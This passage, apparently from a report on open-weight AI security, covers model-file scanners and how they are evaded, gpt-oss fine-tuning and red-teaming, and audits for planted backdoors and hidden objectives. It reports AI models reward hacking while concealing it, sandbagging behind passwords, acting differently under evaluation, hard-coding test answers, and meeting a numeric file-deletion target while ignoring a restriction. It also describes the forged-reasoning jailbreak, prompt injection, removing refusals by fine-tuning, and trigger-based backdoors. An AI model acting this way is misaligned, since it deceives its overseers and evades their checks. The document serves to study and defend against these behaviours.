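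For *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Hugging Face's labels for pickle files in popular, recently created repositories, where developers publish their models. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these files "unsafe", but the researchers read the instructions in all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that needed a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use.

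| Who counted | Examined | Flagged | What a flag meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to 1 April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | 51,700 models | The file could run code, for any purpose |
| Hugging Face, labels collected by Qin and colleagues | 8,859 pickle files | 2,998 "caution", 21 "unsafe" | The file named functions that the scanner did not recognise or considered risky |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 models | 23 models | The model behaved suspiciously when run, and a person confirmed that it was malicious |

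Hugging Face put a warning of some kind on about a third of the files in the second row. People who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

It is hard to reduce false alarms without missing attacks. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 697 harmless files that Hugging Face had either marked unsafe or not scanned, and it flagged 177 of them. Fickling, which allows only a short list of approved functions, flagged nearly every harmless file it could read. *Beyond F1* (2026) reports that a third scanner, ModelScan, was right every time it returned a verdict, but it returned one for only 67 of the 135 groups of models tested.

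Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, which works out what a file would do with each risky function. It then uses an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify whether that behavior is a normal part of loading a model. On their own test set, the scanner caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Attackers have not yet had much chance to adapt to it.

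### Flaws in the scanners

On 29 June 2025 JFrog told PickleScan's maintainers about three ways to get a malicious file past their scanner. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) explains that a scanner is reliable only if it interprets a file exactly as PyTorch will. PickleScan did not always do so. For example, it stopped with an error on some damaged archives that PyTorch loaded anyway. Another flaw let attackers get around PickleScan's list of dangerous functions by using a function closely related to a listed one.

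The maintainers fixed all three flaws in version 0.0.31. JFrog dates the fix to 2 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the release to 9 September. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had a commercial reason to look for flaws, but the maintainers accepted its findings. Public review worked here much as Raymond described, although the repair took more than two months.

The Hacker News reported that researchers at two other firms had found another serious flaw in PickleScan. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, and found that scanners also missed some known malicious models. In 2026 Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven published examples of files that scanners and PyTorch read differently, and the three tools could scan none of them.

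PickleScan's openness also helps attackers, who can test a malicious file on a private copy of the scanner and keep changing it until it passes. Swire makes the same point about widely sold software. An earlier count by Protect AI suggests how much a scanner can overlook. Of more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face, 3,354 could run code when someone loaded or used them, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those as unsafe. Most of them may well have been harmless, but an attacker could have used the same features.

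### A format that holds only data

A more thorough solution is to stop putting instructions in model files. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only the weights and a table of contents. The table lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights in the file. A program that loads the file copies the weights into memory and has no instructions to carry out.

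Hugging Face and two other AI organisations, EleutherAI and Stability AI, then paid for an outside audit and published the results. Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in March 2023. Their *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, none rated high severity. Three were rated medium, three low and three informational, and the consultants could not rate the last.

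The most notable problem was that the library did not check whether a file continued past the end of its weights. An attacker could add a second file in another format to the end, so that two programs opening the same file might load two different models. The auditors built working examples of such files. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data at the end, and by 26 April it had resolved nine of the ten problems. It tried to fix the tenth, which concerned empty blocks of numbers, but had to undo the change because PyTorch produces such blocks in ordinary use.

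EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* emphasises that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. That is accurate, but they also called some findings "significant", rated the library's handling of incoming data as weak, and warned that a short review could not find every flaw.

They had also noticed that the tool for converting old PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code, because it had to open the pickle file first. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and asking users to confirm. HiddenLayer, a security company, later used a malicious PyTorch file to attack the online conversion service.

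Adoption has been slow for old models and much faster for new ones. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025 about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and met a similar popularity threshold. The two figures do not measure a fall over time, because the first includes older repositories, but they suggest that most people who publish popular new models have stopped using pickle. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quoted one of its executives calling safetensors "a de facto standard" for distributing open-weight models.

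Old files are still in use, though. People downloaded repositories containing pickle files about 2.1 billion times a month in early 2025, four times as often as two years earlier. Most of those repositories also offered a safetensors version, which Hugging Face's own software loads when both are available, so the download count overstates the danger.

For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch now has a restricted loader, on by default, that allows only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15% had at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. The developers of some libraries therefore turn it off so that their users' models keep working, which leaves those users without its protection.

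### From report to fix in Ollama

Even when a model file contains no instructions, the program that loads it can have bugs. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer or server. It loads models from GGUF files, which, like safetensors files, hold only data. In early 2026 Dor Attias, a researcher at the security company Cyera, found that an attacker could make Ollama read past the end of a block of memory while loading a GGUF file. Cyera named the flaw Bleeding Llama. Like Heartbleed, it let outsiders who had not logged in copy whatever else was in the server's memory, such as passwords for other services or parts of other people's conversations.

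Attias reported the flaw on 2 February, according to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. Ollama acknowledged it on 25 February and shared a fix, which it released that day in version 0.17.1 (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). Threatroad's *Bleeding Llama* reports that the release notes did not mention a security fix. On 26 February Attias warned Ollama that this omission would leave people running Ollama servers exposed. MITRE, which runs the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, did not respond to a request in early March to list the flaw. Cyera made the flaw public on 5 May.

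The fix took 23 days, and another 69 days passed before users learned why they should install it. Ollama's code is public, so attackers could have found the flaw in the meantime by comparing the code before and after the fix.

It is unclear how many servers stayed unpatched. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, and notices such as ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* repeated the number. That figure includes servers whose owners had already updated, so, unlike Durumeric's scans for Heartbleed, it does not show how far the fix spread.

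Ollama handled some other reports worse. On 27 January 2026 the security firm Striga disclosed two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that together could let an attacker run code on the computer and keep running it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Ollama had fixed neither flaw 90 days later. NewMaxx therefore told Windows users to install the Bleeding Llama fix but turn off automatic updates. Another flaw, which lets an attacker crash Ollama, was still unfixed when Zero Day Initiative published *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) in July, more than 13 months after reporting it to the company.

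### Safe files and unsafe models

Users can fix Bleeding Llama with an ordinary update to Ollama, which protects the computer whichever model it runs. The update doesn't change the model's weights, so any unwanted behaviour in them remains. The safetensors format doesn't remove such behaviour either. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model can save it as a safetensors file, which will load safely and pass a scan for malicious code with the backdoor intact. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) write in *Balancing Transparency and Risk* that it is difficult to guarantee that any public model is free of hidden backdoors.

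## OpenAI's gpt-oss: tested before release, searched for flaws after

In August 2025 OpenAI did something close to an experiment on the many-eyes argument. It released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights. On the same day it offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who could find flaws in the smaller model. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this model can run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers had tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could.

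### The test before release

Developers of open-weight models had often estimated the potential for misuse by checking how often the released model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model before misusing it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after release. Wallace and his colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss before its release, as an attacker might.

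OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot afford to build a model of this quality from scratch. They started with a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns to give more of the kind that are rewarded. Rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests reduced refusals to almost zero, with no loss of general ability.

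For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions about laboratory work. It was weakest at spotting mistakes in lab protocols, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and then trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak program to recover hidden text.

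OpenAI judged the results by its own release rules, the Preparedness Framework. Under these rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already rated o3 below that level, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below it too.

The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. It beat the experts' score on written questions about creating biological threats but was still worse than experts at finding faults in lab protocols. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the model scored about as well as o3 on average. In its broader assessment, SecureBio rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

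Cybersecurity training improved gpt-oss very little. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated break-ins to a computer network without hints. Removing refusals and adding the browser had produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped here because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and rarely found anything useful online. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code on a private computer, but that many attempts on a live system would risk detection.

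OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. This conclusion applies to one model in mid-2025, and by the following spring, closed models were finding hundreds of bugs in Firefox.

### How much the release added

OpenAI also assessed the *marginal risk* of gpt-oss, meaning how much it would add to what people could already do with other open models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in the biology comparison, but on most tests at least one other came close. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

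OpenAI started with DeepSeek's R1 as the main rival, but two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work and narrowed the gap. This exposes a weakness in using marginal risk as a standard for release, because small increases can add up. If each new open model scores two points higher than the best one before it, no single release adds much, but after ten releases the best open model scores twenty points higher. Every developer could have truthfully said that its own contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

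The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so they understated what an attacker could get from those models. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, because the true gap was probably smaller than the measured one. But a determined attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training.

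A company that wants to release a model also has a reason not to find it too dangerous. OpenAI chose the tests, trained the model and made the final judgment, but it asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked highly urgent. One change was a new test built from experts' lab protocols that were not available online, so the model could not have seen the answers.

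Because the weights are public, anyone with enough money can check OpenAI's safety tests by trying to get a more dangerous result than OpenAI did. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. But if somebody succeeds, OpenAI cannot withdraw the model.

### Three weeks of public testing

The contest ran for 21 days on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Each team could submit up to five findings, which were judged by a panel from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Ten winners would receive $50,000 each. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German research centre, reports over 5,900 participants. One contestant, Durner, reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. With that many people taking part, Jim Zemlin's explanation for Heartbleed, that nobody was really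 looking, could hardly apply to gpt-oss.

gpt-oss-20b had seemed difficult to break. In OpenAI's own tests with known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, it gave safe answers 96% to 98% of the time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours on it and judged it exceptionally robust to attackers who could only send it text.

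Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui won a prize for an attack that worked much better. A reasoning model such as gpt-oss writes out its reasoning before it answers, then bases its answer on the conclusions it reached. Ye and Cui found that the model would also rely on text in a user's message if it sounded like the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested the attack on 313 harmful requests. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on both gpt-oss models, compared with at most 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks.

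Forged arguments worked almost as often when they were absurd (60%) as when they were plausible (63%). Style mattered much more. Rewording the forgeries to remove the model's characteristic phrasing, while keeping the argument, cut the success rate across the models tested from 61% to 10%.

Another winning team, from the company Holistic AI and University College London, tested the model running as an agent. In one test, the main agent handed part of a task to a second agent, and an attacker inserted an instruction that looked as if a person had written it. Holistic AI (2025) reports that this attack worked 67% of the time and that it failed completely on the model by itself. The company sells software for overseeing AI systems and is reporting its own success, but the finding is plausible. It matters for defenders because a model that passes safety tests by itself may fail them inside a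 product.

Some failures occurred without an attacker. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that when an instruction combined a numerical target with a restriction, such as deleting 90% of the files in a folder but no important ones, gpt-oss-20b tended to meet the target and ignore the restriction. They tried three ways of naming ten files, three of which were important. With two of them, the model behaved in a risky way in all ten runs. With the third, which put the important files first alphabetically, it did so in only one. The problem disappeared when the instruction said "most" instead of giving a number. Ten runs is a small sample, but a company would want to know about this before letting the model delete files on its servers.

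Lin and colleagues also found that the model could get stuck repeating itself forever. This happened with 162 of 200 test prompts when the software always chose the most probable next fragment of text. An attacker might exploit this flaw to tie up a server. Durner received an honourable mention, in part for evidence that the model behaved differently when it appeared to be under evaluation. If such behaviour is common, developers' own safety tests are less informative than they seem.

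### What the weights contributed

Someone who could only query the model could produce most of these failures. Lin and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: typing ordinary prompts, controlling the labels and formatting around a prompt, and running a private copy with control over how the software chooses each next fragment of text. None of their findings involved changing the weights.

| Failure | Access needed to trigger it | What further access added |
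|---|---|---|
| The model relies on imitations of its own working (Ye and colleagues) | Sending text | Measurements inside the model that helped explain why |
| An agent obeys an instruction that an attacker inserted (Holistic AI) | Sending text to a model that runs as an agent | Nothing that the company's account mentions |
| A numerical target overrides a restriction (Lin and colleagues) | Ordinary prompts | Nothing needed |
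| The model repeats itself without end (Lin and colleagues) | Control over how the software chooses the next fragment | Measurements that suggested a cause |

OpenAI could therefore have run much of the contest on a closed model, and a month later it did something similar. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to apply to look for a single prompt that would get the closed model GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions. By contrast, anyone could download gpt-oss-20b without applying and run thousands of experiments on it at home, without an account that OpenAI might suspend.

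The weights were most useful for explaining the flaw that Ye and Cui had found. A model receives a conversation as one stream of text, with labels marking which parts come from the user, which are the model's own reasoning, and which come from outside sources such as web pages. These labels are supposed to determine how much authority each part has, so the model should treat a command in a web page as information rather than as an order.

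Ye and colleagues tested whether the labels do this inside the model. They put identical copies of ordinary web passages under each label, ran them through the model, and recorded the numbers it computed at each fragment of text. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from those numbers. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only from differences the labels caused.

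Then they applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed all the labels and 85% when they relabelled the entire conversation as the user's. To the extent that the classifier captures what the model uses, writing style had more influence than the labels meant to identify the text.

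The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ranked 626 forgeries by how strongly the classifier identified them as the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. When they hid commands in web pages that an agent was reading, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the commands scored higher as user-written text.

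OpenAI had already measured a symptom of this. Its model card reports that gpt-oss was worse than the closed model o4-mini at following higher-ranking instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. In one such test, gpt-oss-20b gave the right response 64% of the time and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand why. Seven months later, outsiders had partly explained how such failures happen, using tests that required the model's weights. Their explanation does not account for the gap between the two models, because nobody outside OpenAI can make the same measurements on o4-mini.

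### From open models to closed ones

Ye and Cui's attack on gpt-oss also worked on o4-mini, a similar closed model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3, and taught it to reason about written safety policies before answering. Ye and colleagues think this training gave OpenAI's reasoning models of the time their distinctive style, with terse sentences and frequent references to policy. Chat services often hide a model's reasoning by default, but gpt-oss shows all of it. People who studied gpt-oss could therefore learn what the reasoning of OpenAI's similar closed models was likely to look like.

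Researchers already knew that attacks could carry over from open models to closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests, and found that some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. Developers have changed their models many times since, so the study's success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

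More recently, Ye and colleagues tested their attack, first developed for the gpt-oss contest, on four of OpenAI's closed models. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and between 17% and 52% on three versions of GPT-5. Without the attack, all four models refused nearly every request. The researchers also hid instructions in a web page to try to get an agent to send out a file of passwords and other secrets. Ordinary hidden commands worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on all the models.

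Zou's team had copied the same strings from one model to another. Ye and colleagues instead transferred a method, using another model to write each forgery in the style of the model under attack. Blocking particular phrases is less effective against this kind of transfer. Publishing gpt-oss gave thousands of people an inexpensive way to look for flaws, with a prize as an incentive, but the transfer does not show that publication made closed models less safe. The attack only requires sending text, so somebody could have discovered it on o4-mini directly.

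### Who got the repairs

The contest ended with a symposium where fifteen teams presented their work. Several contestants published their findings, and some, including Ye and Cui, also released code. People who find a security flaw in ordinary software usually wait to publish the details until the maintainers have had time to release a fix. Here, anyone could read about the flaws while the August 2025 weights remained in use.

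Ye and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, Durner, and Holistic AI do not mention a corrected version of gpt-oss in their accounts. In April 2026 OpenAI's page on Hugging Face still listed gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as its new open-weight language models. It also listed gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety models built on them that developers can use to check text going into or out of another model. Such checks may catch some attacks, but they don't fix the flaws in gpt-oss.

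The leading closed models can now mostly resist the forgery attack, according to an account that Ye and colleagues last updated in June 2026. They do not say whether the contest contributed to this improvement. OpenAI helped judge the entries, so it certainly knew about the attack and probably made some use of that knowledge.

Ye and colleagues are not satisfied with how the closed models resist. They think these models have learned to be suspicious of text that resembles their own working, but still can't reliably tell where the text came from. Such suspicion will stop some attacks, but it will also lead models to reject some legitimate text and miss attacks that don't look suspicious. The researchers also worry that a model which distrusts its own working will rely on it less, so that reading the working will reveal less about why the model acted as it did. They cite a May 2026 paper in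 which automated attacks of the more general kind, with commands hidden in outside text, still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4.

Even a partial repair reaches the users of a closed model as soon as the developer installs it on its servers. They don't have to do anything, or even know there was a flaw. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5 bounty, it had already deployed the model and said it was still strengthening the protections.

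People who downloaded gpt-oss, by contrast, have to repair or replace their own copies. OpenAI notes in the model card that developers can fine-tune the models to resist jailbreaks they encounter. To do this, a small company that uses gpt-oss-20b in an agent that summarises web pages would have to learn about the forgery attack, collect examples, fine-tune the model, and check that the training had worked and damaged nothing else. Every other company with the same problem would have to do the same or find a repaired version from someone it trusts. If OpenAI published better weights, each company would still have to notice the release and replace its copy.

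The company with the web agent would install a repair, because an attack would expose its own files. A company that offers a public chatbot based on gpt-oss also has reason to protect it against its users. Someone who wants harmful help from a private copy would ignore the repair. But that person hardly needs the forgery attack, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, as Wallace and colleagues did before the release.

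## Searching published weights for hidden behaviour

The people who tested gpt-oss were looking for unintended faults. A backdoor is harder to find because whoever plants it chooses the trigger, and will pick one that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit. Jia Tan similarly hid the xz backdoor where reviewers were unlikely to look.

Planting a hidden behaviour in a model takes little effort. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of detection methods, describes a harmless example. The researchers had one model answer ordinary questions while working in a fact about whales. They then trained a second model to answer this way whenever a question came with the tag "DEPLOY-7", which they added to about a fifth of the training questions. Without the tag, the second model never mentions whales, so someone who downloaded it could ask thousands of questions about cooking or tax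 law without noticing the hidden behaviour.

People who have a model's weights can inspect its internals as well as question it. Researchers test whether this is enough to uncover hidden behaviour by running auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

### The hidden-objective audit

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one of these games for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a high score in reinforcement learning rather than the quality the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model identified its objective.

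That result is encouraging, but the sample was very small. The auditors investigated only one model, with no clean model included, so the game could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. The game is also hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer can't play again.

Anthropic's researchers therefore built an AI agent to play in place of the humans (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which are meant to translate the numbers computed inside a model into something a person can read. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks those numbers down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. In one published run, the agent used the interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended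 bottled water too often, then confirmed this.

A single agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to stick with an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, and they warn that its results on the game may be unrepresentative.

Bricken and colleagues found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. Outsiders who download a typical open-weight model get the weights that the interpretability tools require, but not the training data. The 42% therefore doesn't measure how well they would do with the weights alone.

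### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench repeats the test on more models and without the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everybody else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the model from confessing. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and strength of concealment training.

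The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and one correct guess was enough to succeed. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Tools that read the model's internals gave limited help. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference, and with the stronger concealment training they lowered the rate by more than three percentage points. One tool shifted the model's internal numbers in a direction associated with honesty. The altered models often output confessions to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its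 success rate fell to 22.3%.

Sometimes a tool found the evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

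The best results came from running the model outside its usual chat format. In the most successful version, a second model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as plain text, without user or assistant labels. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another version made the target write the user's next message. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers then wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up by asking it questions under different affiliations. The agent identified the flattery in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped identify it.

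Sheshadri and colleagues class these as black-box methods because they only send the model text and read its output. But a company that sells access to a closed model usually controls the format of the conversation, while people who run a model on their own computers can send it any text they like. Publishing the weights can therefore help auditors who never examine them.

Even the best method did poorly against careful concealment. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, the tools averaged a 22.2% success rate, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A more capable investigator might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning like theirs leaves traces that may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely.

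### A search that included clean models

All 56 of those models had hidden behaviour. A company deciding whether to install a downloaded model doesn't know whether that model does, so a method that flags every model is useless to it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game, run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, that included models with and without hidden behaviour.

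Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. To mislead the searchers, the team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages halfway through an answer. The passwords were hard to find by chance. One sandbagging model, Oak, did badly on hacking challenges when the description of its tools used the normal four-space indentation, but did well when the indentation was two spaces.

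A second team of three or four people had the weights and 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internals, but could not yet train them. They judged one of the five correctly. They suspected all three clean models and wrote that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two models with hidden behaviour. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

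The searchers had one promising signal, from a classifier that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal numbers. It correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model, but the harmless habits also set it off, and the team did not trust it enough to rely on it. A real attacker might be even harder to catch, because the rules forbade the first team from training its models to defeat such tools. However, Taylor and colleagues had only one team of searchers, who ran out of time before trying some tests that would probably have caught Oak.

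Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a much better result at Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two clean models. But the researchers had not trained the three models to conceal the sabotage.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Auditors in these games look for any suspicious behaviour. Searching only for a trigger phrase is easier to automate. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it makes the model do.

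The scanner relies on the observations that models with backdoors tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples they were trained on, and that they process a prompt in an unusual way when it contains the trigger. The scanner first gets the model to produce text without giving it a question, which may reveal pieces of those examples. It then collects recurring strings and tries each one in a prompt. It measures how each string changes the probabilities of the model's next words and the behaviour of its attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much each fragment of text draws on earlier ones. The highest-scoring strings are the suspected triggers. These measurements require the weights, but the scanner doesn't have to train anything.

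*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a detection method identified 36 of 41 models that had learned to produce one fixed output, the largest of which had 14 billion weights. The method reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a harder kind of backdoor, which made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

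| Test | Planted behaviour found | Clean models flagged | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None included | One model, trained to conceal its objective |
| Bricken and colleagues, pooled agents | In 42% of attempts | None included | The same model, with its training data |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | In 58% of attempts | None included | Ten guesses per attempt |
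| Taylor and colleagues, no training allowed | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 | Opponents tried to mislead the searchers |
| Taylor and colleagues, training allowed | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 | The same models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 | No training to conceal |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 | Fixed trigger phrases |

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The false alarm rate matters on a site such as Hugging Face, where backdoors are presumably rare. If 100 models out of 100,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would report 88 real backdoors along with 999 false alarms.

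The scanner also works best on triggers that are fixed strings of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption, that a model leaks traces of its backdoor when it generates text without a prompt. The backdoor in this test responded to a theme, a user who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, but the later steps have little to analyse if nothing leaks.

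Other methods have had similar trouble with triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes tools that tried to infer such triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

Someone searching for a backdoor may not need to find its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one could also set off a backdoor, wherever in the prompt they appeared. An attacker who expects a search can try to prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

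Recognising a trigger when it arrives is much easier than discovering it beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when they saw a particular sequence. Features inside the models separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Classifiers can sometimes detect a backdoor without anyone knowing its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites classifiers that used a model's internal numbers to detect when a backdoor was about to act, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A company that runs its own copy of a model could use such a classifier as an alarm, although an attacker who knew about it might train the backdoor to evade it.

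### Backdoors that nobody can find

Even if these failures are due only to immature tools, better tools may not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are backdoors no practical search can find, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. Their models are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans.

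One construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The dishonest company adds a signature checker to the loan model. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as its signature. Almost no application contains a valid signature by chance, so the model gives the same answers as a clean one. When a customer pays the company, it gives them an application with the right last digits, and the checker overrides the normal decision and approves the loan.

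The bank could test this model for years without seeing the backdoor work. It would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which this model differs from the clean one. Seeing doctored applications would not help, because a valid signature on one message does not let anyone sign another.

Even with the weights, the bank can't produce an application that triggers the backdoor. But it might notice that the model contains a signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. For this construction, they proved only that someone who can query the model but not see its weights can't detect the backdoor.

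They proved a stronger result for two much simpler kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. In the first kind, the model computes

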